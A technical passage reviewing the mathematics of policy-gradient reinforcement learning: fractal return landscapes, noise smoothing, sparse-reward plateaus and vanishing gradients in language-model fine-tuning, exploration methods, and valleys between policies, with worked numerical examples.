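The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast small differences grow. Suppose that two copies of a system start a tiny distance $\delta$ apart and run under the same policy. After $t$ steps they are roughly $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ apart, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. The maximal exponent, used here throughout, takes the direction in which the gap $\Delta_t$ grows fastest:

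$$\lambda=\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \limsup_{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert\to0}\ \frac1t\log\frac{\lVert\Delta_t\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}.$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, the copies converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until the gap is as large as the system's range of motion allows. Chaotic systems typically have positive exponents, but a positive exponent does not imply chaos, since a pencil balanced on its tip also has one.

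*Hölder continuity* measures how rough a function is. A function $f$ is Hölder continuous at $x$ with exponent $\alpha$ if, for some constant $C$ and all $y$ near $x$,

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, known as Lipschitz continuity, making a step 100 times smaller makes the bound on the change in $f$ 100 times smaller. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the bound becomes only 10 times smaller. If the largest exponent that works at a point is below 1, the function has no derivative there.

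### How rough the landscape can be

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, connected the two exponents. They considered a deterministic policy with parameters $\theta$ that runs forever and pays a cost at each step, so that the learner minimises the discounted total $J(\theta)=\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$. They assumed that the states stay within a bounded region and that the next state, the cost and the action are all Lipschitz continuous. They also assumed that the gap between neighbouring trajectories never exceeds a constant times $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. If $\lambda>-\log\gamma$, then $J$ is Hölder continuous with exponent

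$$\alpha=\frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda}<1.$$

With the common discount factor $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold $-\log\gamma$ is about 0.01, so a gap that grows by just over 1% per step exceeds it.

The proof starts with two nearby starting states and splits the future at the step $T\approx\frac1\lambda\log\frac1\delta$, when the gap has grown from $\delta$ to about the size of the whole region. Before $T$, the costs differ at most in proportion to the gap. The discounted differences $\gamma^t\delta e^{\lambda t}$ grow with $t$, so the last ones dominate and the sum is of order $\gamma^T$. After $T$, the trajectories may be completely different, but the costs are bounded, so the rest of the sum is at most a constant times $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. Both parts are therefore of order

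$$\gamma^T=\delta^{-\log\gamma/\lambda}.$$

Wang and colleagues extended the bound from starting states to policies by writing the difference between two policies as a discounted sum of single deviations. In each deviation, the agent takes the new policy's action once, at a state the new policy visits, and then returns to the old policy. This shifts the next state slightly, so the bound for starting states applies to each deviation, and the discounted sum has the same exponent. This step requires the bound on diverging trajectories to hold at every state the new policy visits.

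Their one-dimensional example reaches this limit. The state $s$ is a number between −1 and 1. At each step the policy multiplies it by $\theta$, the system clips the result to that range, and the cost is $|s|$. With $\theta=1.1$, a state that starts at exactly 0 stays there, with zero cost. Any displacement from 0 grows by 10% per step until the state reaches the edge, where the cost remains 1 per step. The Lyapunov exponent is $\log1.1\approx0.095$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the Hölder exponent is about 0.105.

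If the system starts at one millionth instead of 0, it reaches the edge after 145 steps. The costs from then on add up to $0.99^{145}/0.01\approx23$, and the earlier steps bring the total to about 26, out of a possible 100. Starting a million times closer to 0 still gives a total cost of about 6.

The theorem limits how rough the function can be, but a particular function may be smoother. For instance, a constant cost gives a flat landscape no matter how chaotic the system is. The example proves that the same assumptions cannot guarantee a better exponent. However, its roughness occurs at a single unstable point and appears as the starting state changes, not as the policy's parameters change.

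In a second example from the same paper, the roughness is in the parameters. The policy draws its action uniformly between $\theta_1s+\theta_2$ and $\theta_1s+2\theta_2$, starting from $s=0$. The state stays at 0 when $\theta_2=0$ but moves away for any positive $\theta_2$, and the cost rises with the same exponent as before.

The word "fractal" suggests more than this, namely roughness at every scale and almost everywhere. The classic case is the Weierstrass function, which Wang and colleagues plotted for comparison:

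$$W(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}0.6^n\cos(7^n\pi x).$$

Each term is 0.6 times as high as the one before but oscillates seven times as fast, so its slopes are 4.2 times as steep. The full sum has no derivative anywhere. Its Hölder exponent, $-\log0.6/\log7\approx0.26$, follows the same formula, with 0.6 as the discount factor and $\log7$ as the Lyapunov exponent. The discounted cost of a chaotic system is also a sum of terms that get smaller but vary faster, so a similar structure is plausible, but the evidence for actual robots is numerical.

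### Evidence from simulated robots

Wang and colleagues estimated the Hölder exponent $\alpha$ by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a policy's parameters and measuring how the variance of the resulting costs shrinks with $\sigma$. In a smooth landscape, the variance is proportional to $\sigma^2$ for small $\sigma$. If $\alpha<1$, it shrinks more slowly, as $\sigma^{2\alpha}$. For an inverted pendulum, the variance scaled as $\sigma^{1.98}$, which is consistent with a smooth landscape. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum with a motor at only one joint, they estimated $\alpha\approx0.43$.

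They also varied the discount factor. A hopping robot's cost, plotted along the gradient direction, was almost a straight line at $\gamma=0.8$, visibly rough at 0.9 and much rougher at 0.99. The theory predicts this, because the threshold $-\log\gamma$ is 0.22 at $\gamma=0.8$, more than twenty times its value at 0.99. Using $\gamma=0.8$ would reduce roughness, but a reward 20 steps away would then count for only about 1% of its value.

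The plots used only the first 1,000 steps of each sum, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. They can show roughness at the step sizes tested, down to $10^{-7}$ for the acrobot, but they cannot show that the full sum is not differentiable.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured Lyapunov exponents of trained controllers in deterministic simulations. Robots that took no actions had an exponent of zero, so any chaos came from the controller's interaction with the robot. With Dreamer V3, a method that learns a model of its environment, the Lyapunov exponent was 0.161 for a walking robot and 0.034 for a running one. Both are well above the threshold of 0.01, and the guaranteed Hölder exponents are only about 0.06 and 0.30. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, SAC and TD3 produced negative Lyapunov exponents, so the theorem gives no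 reason to expect roughness there.

The Lyapunov exponent depends on how the agent is trained as well as on the task. When Young and Pugeault penalised Dreamer V3 for behaviour whose predicted outcomes diverged, the exponent for a standing robot fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while the average reward fell only from 973 to 962.

A Hölder continuous function has no jumps. If the theorem's assumptions held for their robots, the sudden collapses that Rahn and colleagues measured would be extremely steep slopes, not discontinuities. But foot contacts, and episodes that end when a robot falls, may violate those assumptions and create jumps.

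Roughness can also make the baseline that policy gradient methods subtract from the return less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argued that a small policy update can change the true expected return too quickly for the network that estimates it to keep up. Giving that network more training steps per update let a plain policy gradient method match or beat PPO on standard robot tasks. This result fits their explanation but does not show that roughness is the cause, because a more accurate baseline would also help on a smooth landscape.

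### Random actions blur the landscape

Policy gradient methods often succeed on tasks where, in theory, the gradient may not exist. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) attribute this to smoothing, known mathematically as *mollification*, from the random actions the methods take during training.

Let $Q(a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in some fixed situation and following the policy from then on. A Gaussian policy picks actions around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, so its expected return is a weighted average of $Q$ over nearby actions,

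$$L(\mu,\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\int Q(z)\,e^{-(z-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dz.$$

This is also the formula for heat spreading along a rod. If $Q$ is the starting temperature along the rod, $L$ is the temperature at position $\mu$ after a time $\sigma^2$. Heat flow removes fine detail first, because it multiplies the height of a ripple $\cos(k\mu)$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.1$, a ripple with $k=1$ keeps 99.5% of its height, while one with $k=100$ practically disappears.

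The blurred function has a slope for every positive $\sigma$, even if $Q$ has none:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mu+\sigma w)\,w\big],$$

where $w$ is a standard normal random number. The formula uses only returns, which the learner can sample. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows that it turns into the slope of $Q$ itself as $\sigma$ goes to zero. If $Q$ has no slope, that limit may not exist, and estimates get noisier on the way there. If $Q$ changes like $|\Delta a|^\alpha$ near the mean, a single sample's contribution is of order $\sigma^{\alpha-1}$ even with a perfect baseline. For $\alpha=0.105$, reducing $\sigma$ tenfold makes it about eight times larger.

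Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, had already proved smoothness for the expected return of whole episodes, without any assumption about the dynamics. For a Gaussian policy whose mean is linear in a set of features, they showed that

$$\lVert\nabla^2J\rVert\le\frac{2\varphi^2R}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(1+\frac{2\gamma}{\pi(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

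where $\varphi$ is the largest possible length of the feature vector and $R$ the largest reward. The bound is finite but can be enormous. With $\varphi=R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it is about 130 million, and halving $\sigma$ quadruples it. It also explains why the random policy in the second example of the 2023 paper could be rough, since its randomness vanishes at exactly the point where the landscape is rough.

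### What the blurring costs

Blurring also changes the function the learner maximizes. Suppose a policy controls two motors and $Q$ has a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.01 in both directions. With $\sigma=0.1$, the average return at the top is $0.01^2/(0.01^2+0.1^2)$, about 1% of the original height. A broad hill of height 0.2 and width 1 would keep almost all of its height. The gradient would then point towards the worse solution, even if it were estimated accurately.

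Other kinds of noise have the same problem. Wang and colleagues relate it to the uncertainty principle, by which a function and its frequency spectrum cannot both be narrow. Noise that removes ripples of a certain width must spread over a comparable distance, so it also flattens any peak of that width. An intermediate amount of noise should work best, because too little leaves the landscape rough and too much erases the solution or makes the gradient estimates too variable.

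One could start with a lot of noise and gradually reduce it. For a single state, the heat equation implies that a Gaussian policy with $\sigma>0$ is never at a strict local maximum if it can adjust both its mean and its variance, so it cannot get stuck on an isolated peak until its noise is gone. It may still end up on a minor peak, and with many states the uphill directions can cancel out.

Reducing the noise is equivalent to running heat flow backwards, which is an ill-posed problem because tiny errors in the blurred landscape become huge ones in the sharp landscape. Undoing the blur of the $k=100$ ripple above would multiply any error by $e^{50}$. The blurred landscape therefore gives very little information about the fine structure of the sharp one. Gradually reducing the noise may still work because the learner collects new data at every noise level, but where it ends up may depend on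 small chance events along the way. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) adds that the common practice of learning $\sigma$ together with the other parameters invalidates the known convergence proofs for a standard policy gradient method.

Wang and colleagues tested four fixed noise levels on a hopping robot learning to stand, with five runs at each level. Training was stable and successful at $\sigma=0.05$ and 0.5, but not at 0.005 or 5. The noise-free landscape was rough around the initial policy and smooth around the final one. The pattern fits the theory, but very small noise also reduces exploration and makes gradient estimates noisier, and either effect could explain the failure at 0.005. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that more random policies gave smoother objectives in some environments but not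 in others, so the benefit of noise also varies by task.

A simulated drone with two propellers illustrated the drawback. The propellers must push with equal force when the drone hovers, or it flips over, so the landscape has a sharp spike at the optimal policy. The researchers computed this policy with classical control theory and started training from it with $\sigma=0.1$. The return fell after one round of training and never recovered. The drone's dynamics are not chaotic, so a landscape can be hard to climb even without fractal structure.

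Wang and colleagues conclude that the noise filtered out the spike. Their update rule could also explain the initial fall, because it rescaled every gradient to the same length. At an optimum the true gradient is zero, so an estimate from 16 episodes is mostly random error, but the rule still takes a full step in that direction. The learner's failure to recover is better evidence for their conclusion.

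### Finite episodes

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the chaotic behaviour to an infinite time horizon, a continuous range of states and exponential divergence. If episodes have a fixed number of steps and the dynamics, policy and cost are differentiable, the objective is differentiable too. The sum of the first ten terms of the Weierstrass function is likewise smooth, although its last term has slopes of up to about 1.3 million.

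Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, give a limit on how steep a finite episode can be. If one step stretches a gap by at most a factor $K$, and the reward changes at most $K_R$ times as much as the state, then the return over $T$ steps changes at most

$$K_R\,\frac{(\gamma K)^T-1}{\gamma K-1}$$

times as much as the starting state. The one-dimensional example reaches this bound right next to its balance point. With $K=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the slope there is about 57,000 for an episode of 100 steps and about $10^{38}$ for one of 1,000. Such a slope can only last for an absurdly short distance, because the total cost cannot exceed 100, so in practice it acts like a jump. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also point out that most practical systems contain some noise of their own, such as sensor errors, which can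 restore smoothness in the same way as random actions.

### Why a language model's expected reward is smooth

A language model that samples its answers does not meet the first two of these conditions. Its answers have a maximum length and use a finite vocabulary, so its expected reward, the sum of probability times score introduced earlier, has finitely many terms. The scores are fixed numbers, even if the checker only passes or fails an answer, and each probability is a product of softmax terms. The sum is therefore as smooth as the network that computes the softmax inputs. The same is true of models that use tools, as long as the number of steps is limited and the tools' responses depend on the model's actions but not directly on its parameters.

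Published bounds for simpler softmax policies agree. Papini and colleagues proved that the curvature is finite in any environment, with a bound that grows as $1/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. For a tabular policy, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a bound of $8/(1-\gamma)^3$ for rewards between 0 and 1, which is eight million at $\gamma=0.99$. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) studies finite episodes in which each step has its own table. When the tables for later steps stay fixed, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps left.

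A short calculation gives a limit on the slope for full-length answers. Take a pass-or-fail reward with success probability $p$, and suppose that no token's log-probability has a gradient longer than $G$. The slope of the expected reward in any direction is the covariance between the reward and the sum of the token gradients in that direction. Given the earlier tokens, each token's gradient averages to zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. For answers of at most $T$ tokens, this gives

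$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\le G\sqrt{T\,p(1-p)}.$$

An answer 100 times as long can therefore raise this limit only tenfold, whereas the slope in the one-dimensional example grew exponentially with length. But $G$ may be large in a deep network, so the landscape can still be steep.

Smoothness has other exceptions besides models that always pick the most probable token. A model that cuts off all tokens below a probability threshold can change its answers abruptly. Many large models also send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and a tiny parameter change can change which ones are used. These effects create jumps between smooth regions, without roughness at every scale.

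If a language model's training stalls, the cause must therefore be steep curvature, plateaus, valleys or sampling noise, all of which can occur even when the expected return is smooth. For example, the expected return of the two-gene policy is a polynomial, so it has derivatives of every order, but it still has a valley.

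## Mathematical results on sparse rewards and plateaus

A smooth return landscape can still be almost perfectly flat when a reward comes only after many correct steps in a row. A policy that nearly always fails will still nearly always fail after a small change, so its return barely moves.

### A chain of twenty correct steps

Suppose an episode has up to 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and 20 right actions earn a reward of 1. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million episodes. If each update uses 1,000 episodes, about 999 of every 1,000 updates contain no success.

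This looks like a sampling problem, but exact gradients don't solve it. If the policy takes the right action at step $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected return is the product $J=p_1p_2\cdots p_{20}$. With one softmax parameter $\theta_i$ per step, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=J\,(1-p_i).$$

Every slope is positive throughout, so there is no valley, but at the start each slope is only about 0.0000005. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the policy needs about 240,000 updates to learn the chain, and nearly 90% of them pass before its success rate reaches 1 in 100,000.

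A supervised learner that sees the right actions would maximise $\log J$ instead. The slope of $\log J$ at each step is $1-p_i$. At the start this is one half, which is a million times steeper than the slope of $J$. The slope in reinforcement learning has an extra factor of $J$ because the learner has to produce a success before it can learn from it.

Agarwal and colleagues proved a general version for a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions, only one of which leads towards the reward. If the policy picks that action with a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient has norm at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, even though the policy is far from optimal. The same bound holds for higher derivatives up to an order of about $H/(40\log 2H)$, so methods that also use curvature get no useful direction either. The parameters in this result are the action probabilities, so the softmax rule does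 not cause the small gradients.

The constants in the proof are loose, so the result bounds the gradient only for chains of more than about 560 states. At $H=600$ the bound is already about $3\times10^{-72}$. For short chains, a direct calculation like the one above is more informative.

Some methods solve the chain quickly. A learner that records which action ended each episode makes at most one mistake per step, so it earns the reward within 21 episodes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that known exploration algorithms solve their chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. However, these methods rely on information about how far each episode got. If every episode ran for all 20 steps and revealed only whether it passed or failed, no method could do better than trying combinations of actions, about half a million on average.

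### Questions on which every answer scores the same

Language models face a version of this problem on single questions. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt $x$ satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla J(x)\rVert\le6LB\;\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3},$$

where $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to that prompt. $L$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $B$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs before the softmax. The average reward does not appear in the bound. A model that always gets the same mediocre score on a prompt learns as little from it as a model that always fails.

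The same bound applies to PPO's gradient at the start of each iteration. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't help much, because they rescale the whole batch, so a flat prompt still contributes very little compared with the others.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts. The standard deviation of its reward is then $\sqrt{0.0001\times0.9999}\approx0.01$, compared with 0.5 for a question it answers correctly half the time. This difference lowers the bound of Razin and colleagues by a factor of only 14. The covariance argument at the end of the previous section, which also works for graded rewards, gives a limit proportional to the standard deviation itself, so that limit falls by a factor of 50. In the simplified model of Ge and colleagues, the limit is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and falls by a factor of 2,500. The theorem therefore understates how small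 the gradient can be.

With GRPO, a group of 16 answers to this question contains at least one success with probability $1-0.9999^{16}$, or about 0.16%. That is about one group in 625, and the others contribute nothing.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 and T5-base, both small models even by 2023 standards. Three of the seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied. On two of these three, prompts with less reward variation tended to improve less under PPO (correlations of 0.46 and 0.48), while the correlations under supervised training were much weaker (0.05 and 0.16).

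Poor exploration could also explain this pattern, so they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute exact gradients. They first trained each network to spread its guesses over several labels per input. Then, for some inputs, they rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to learn these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning but at most as fast as $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$ for supervised training. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6 at a standard deviation of 0.01.

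Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and bonuses for randomness did not raise the training reward, but a short supervised phase did. On a question-answering dataset, it raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. A supervised phase that used labels for only 1% of the prompts and ran for 40% of the usual steps was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with a full supervised phase.

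Larger models and checkable answers have not removed the problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of about 17,000 mathematics problems when it had 32 attempts at each. Bonuses for randomness again failed, because they made the model's output increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, quantified the role of the starting model in a setting with fixed features and one correct answer per question. If the base model gives that answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of answers to check grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. A base model that guesses among $k$ tokens at each of $N$ positions has $\alpha=k^{-N}$, so the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If a checker instead confirms each token as the model writes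 it, the worst-case number grows only in proportion to $Nk$. For 20 binary choices, ignoring other factors, this reduces the number from about a million to 40.

### When success needs two rare skills

Success rates multiply when a task needs several skills. If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each of two steps right, it completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average, which is the case worked out above.

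Practicing the two skills separately makes first successes much easier to find. On a task that needs only one of the skills, the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. Finding a first success on both separate tasks takes 200 attempts in total on average, compared with 10,000 for the combined task. If practice raises each skill to 50%, the model succeeds at the combined task a quarter of the time, and 99% of groups contain both successes and failures.

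If the two success rates are $a$ and $b$, the return is $J=ab$, so the gain from improving the first skill is proportional to $b$. This is epistasis, as in the two-gene example. But here one skill affects only the size of the gain from improving the other, never its sign, so the result is a plateau and not a valley.

Real skills are not independent. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school-level word problems so that each answer became an input to the next problem. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.79% of single problems. If success on each problem were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06%. Further training on single problems raised this only to 39.42%, while training on single problems and then on pairs raised it to 56.22%.

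The model evidently also had to learn to carry results forward, which it could not practise on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar weakness where the output of one skill becomes the input to another, because practice on isolated skills rarely includes such inputs. The increase from $0.01\times0.01$ to $0.5\times0.5$ is therefore a best case.

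Starting with short tasks still takes fewer samples in theory. Motwani and colleagues showed in a simplified model that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is proportional to the number of samples times the success rate. Training directly on chains of length $H$ therefore needs batches that grow exponentially with $H$, while a curriculum that adds one step at a time needs batches that grow only in proportion to $H$, provided the model does not forget earlier steps. In their experiments, accuracy on chains of five was 3.57% before training, 1.49% after training only on such chains, and 9.82% after training with a curriculum.

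### Learning one task at a time

Easy tasks can also delay harder ones. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a policy that faces two situations with two actions each, where a different action is right in each situation. The policy has separate parameters for the two situations and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates, and let $v_1=J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2=J_2(1-J_2)$ be the variances of the two rewards. With exact gradients and very small steps, the first success rate changes at the rate

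$$\dot J_1=v_1\,(2v_1-v_2),$$

and the second follows the same equation with the indices swapped. Inside the brackets, $2v_1$ is what the task gains from its own successes, and $v_2$ is what it loses because the other task pulls the shared parameter the opposite way.

If the policy succeeds 50% of the time at the first task and 10% at the second, the first improves at a rate of 0.10 while the second gets worse. Once the policy has mastered the first task, that task no longer interferes with the second, but the second now produces few successes to learn from. It improves at a rate of 0.0045 when its success rate is 5%, and at only 0.0002 when its success rate is 1%. The total return therefore rises, stays level for a long time, and then rises again.

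Both ingredients are necessary. Without the shared parameter, the tasks don't suppress each other and long plateaus are rare. With supervised training, the tasks still conflict, but a low success rate no longer slows learning, and there are no plateaus. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of tasks to eight, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to cross than the one before. One explanation they offer is that performance on the last tasks to be learned has been declining the longest. They caution that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, possibly because learning one task often helps with another.

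Qu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a language model. When they trained it on one easy and one unrelated hard problem, it quickly mastered the easy one and stalled on the hard one. Using a closely related easy problem instead helped somewhat, but the model still learned the hard problem more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. After training on 256 problems of each kind, the model could solve fewer of the hard problems than after training on only the hard ones.

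Training can even create a plateau on a single question that the model could answer well at the start. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) proves that a policy gradient method can make the best answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. This *coverage collapse*, as the paper calls it, can happen even when the gradients are exact, every answer has its own parameter, and the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six.

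For example, suppose that the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 10%, a decent answer earns 0.9 and has a probability of 40%, and thousands of answers that earn 0 share the remaining 50%. Both good answers earn more than the average reward of 0.46, but the decent one is four times as common, so the gradient raises its parameter about three times as fast. By the time the average reward reaches 0.85, the probability of the best answer has fallen below 2%. It then drops below one in a billion before it recovers, while the average reward stays close to 0.9.

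A penalty for drifting from the base model does not prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. Huang and colleagues instead use a stronger penalty and repeatedly reset its reference point to the latest policy. In the ideal form of this method, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The ratio of the best answer's probability to the decent one's therefore grows by a factor of $e^{0.1\eta}$ each round, however rare the best answer is.

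### Searching flat ground

On a plateau, the gradient estimate is mostly error. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (Morere, Francis and colleagues, 2020) describes training there as a random walk through parameter space. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, a random walk that starts at distance $R$ from the centre of a target region with radius $r$ reaches that region with probability $(r/R)^{d-2}$, even with unlimited time. For $r/R=\tfrac12$ and 100 parameters, the probability is about $3\times10^{-30}$.

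The formula probably overstates the difficulty for neural networks, because many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour and useful regions need not be small balls. But it understates the difficulty when every reward is exactly zero and nothing else adds noise, because a plain policy gradient method then does not update the policy at all.

Exploration methods keep track of where the learner has been and direct it elsewhere. The simplest add a *novelty bonus* to the reward, for example $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of earlier visits to situation $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This favours unfamiliar situations even where the original reward is flat. Exact situations rarely recur in large environments, so practical versions replace the count with a substitute, such as a network's error in predicting what happens next. *MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad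 and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of these.

The exploration bonus disappears as states become familiar, and this can happen too early. A learner at the entrance of two corridors may use up the bonus near the start of one, follow the other to its end, and later have no incentive to return to the first. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this *detachment*. It also describes *derailment*, in which the random actions meant for exploration prevent the learner from returning to a promising state.

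One remedy is to keep a *policy cover*, a collection of earlier policies that together reach everything found so far. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) does this and starts new training episodes from the situations these policies reach. If the current network forgets how to reach a region, an older one can still reach it. The paper proves that the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the length of the task in environments with a limited number of states. It can grow exponentially for plain policy gradients from a single starting state.

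*Go-Explore* keeps an archive of interestingly different states instead of policies. It returns to a promising state, explores from there and adds any new states it finds. In the 20-step chain, a learner that always continues from the furthest saved state needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total, because it doesn't have to repeat its earlier successes by luck.

Go-Explore's best-known result is on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross many dangerous rooms for few rewards. Bootstrapped DQN, an earlier method that explores with several competing estimates of future reward, scored only 100 points. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Go-Explore substantially exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. Such methods need a way to return to a saved state, which is easy in a simulator, and a useful rule for deciding which states count as different.

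A language model can trivially return to an earlier state, because its state is the text so far. Qu and colleagues gave a model the opening of a human-written solution to continue. This made rewards frequent enough to learn from, and the model also got better at solving the same problems without the opening. Without a human solution, however, it is hard to know which openings are worth saving. Reaching a new room in a game is clearly progress, but a wrong start to a proof may look as promising as a right one.

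### Why a valley is harder to cross

Crossing a plateau takes time but does not reduce reward. If a policy drifts across a region of equal return, training does not push it back, so useful changes can accumulate by chance. This is why random changes to the lookup tables often freed the policies that Rubin and Ringel studied. Even a tiny novelty bonus can determine the direction of training on a plateau, because no difference in return opposes it.

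Adding a small penalty for each right action in the 20-step chain creates a valley. If the penalty is 0.01, completing the chain gives a total reward of 0.80, while an immediate mistake gives 0. For a random policy, the final reward contributes about +0.000002 to the slope in $p_1$, and the penalties contribute about −0.02. The penalties therefore push the policy away from the solution about 10,000 times more strongly than the final reward pulls it closer, and the policy learns to fail at the first step. Zhang and colleagues tested exploration methods on a similar task with two chains and a small negative reward for each step in the right direction.

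A novelty bonus can still get a learner across the valley, but it must now exceed the penalty for each step and not fade before the learner finds the final reward. An archive is less sensitive to the penalty if it keeps new states regardless of the reward collected on the way. The learner that remembers its mistakes still needs at most 21 episodes. A policy gradient method, by contrast, keeps only its current policy, and each update makes that policy less likely to enter the valley.

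## Mathematical results on valleys and early commitment

Whether the 20-step chain with penalties contains a valley depends on how the policy can change. If the policy improves at the early steps first, it incurs penalties long before it earns the final reward. But if probability moves directly from episodes that fail at once, which earn 0, to complete episodes, which earn 0.80, the return rises from the beginning.

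### No valleys between complete answers

The same argument works for a language model. Its expected return is $J=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$, and the score $r(y)$ of an answer doesn't depend on the model, so $J$ is linear in the answer probabilities. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from answer $y$ to a better answer $y'$ changes the return by

$$\varepsilon\,\big(r(y')-r(y)\big),$$

which is always positive. If the model gives the best answer in a growing share of cases and otherwise behaves as before, its return rises at a constant rate until it reaches the optimum.

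A language model doesn't pick complete answers from a list, but it can still follow this path. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formula for mixing two policies situation by situation:

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)}.$$

Here $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_2(s)$ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in situation $s$, so the mixture gives each policy more weight in the situations it visits more often. The mixture earns $\alpha J_1+(1-\alpha)J_2$, which is never less than the worse policy earns. Zeng and colleagues proved that such a path exists in tasks with finitely many situations, provided that every policy eventually reaches all of them. Their proof covers policies stored as tables and a class of very wide neural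 networks. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the mixture produces the same distribution of answers as tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which of the two models writes the whole answer.

A learner may not find a path even if one exists, because computing the mixture requires already having the better policy. Zeng and colleagues also describe a volcano-shaped function on which one can travel between any two points without going below the lower one. But the gradient is zero at the bottom of the crater, so a climber that starts exactly there doesn't move.

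### How parameters bring valleys back

Valleys return when the policy's parameters cannot move probability freely between answers. As an illustration, suppose that a policy makes two binary choices and earns 0.5 for 00, 1 for 11, and 0 for the mixed pairs 01 and 10. If a single probability $q$ of choosing 1 governs both choices, the return is

$$J(q)=0.5\,(1-q)^2+q^2.$$

The expected return is 0.5 at $q=0$, falls to 0.33 at $q=\tfrac13$, and does not reach 0.5 again until $q=\tfrac23$. With one parameter there is no way around the dip, so gradient ascent from any start below one third converges to always answering 00. A policy that answered 00 half the time and 11 the other half would have an expected return of 0.75, but at $q=\tfrac12$ half of the answers are mixed pairs, and the expected return is only 0.375.

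Two separate probabilities $p$ and $q$ don't help as long as the choices are independent. The return is then

$$J(p,q)=\tfrac13+\tfrac32\left(p-\tfrac13\right)\left(q-\tfrac13\right).$$

Every route from 00 to 11 must cross $p=\tfrac13$, where the return is one third for any $q$. The two-gene policy from the first section has a valley for the same reason. It cannot make AB more common without also producing Ab and aB.

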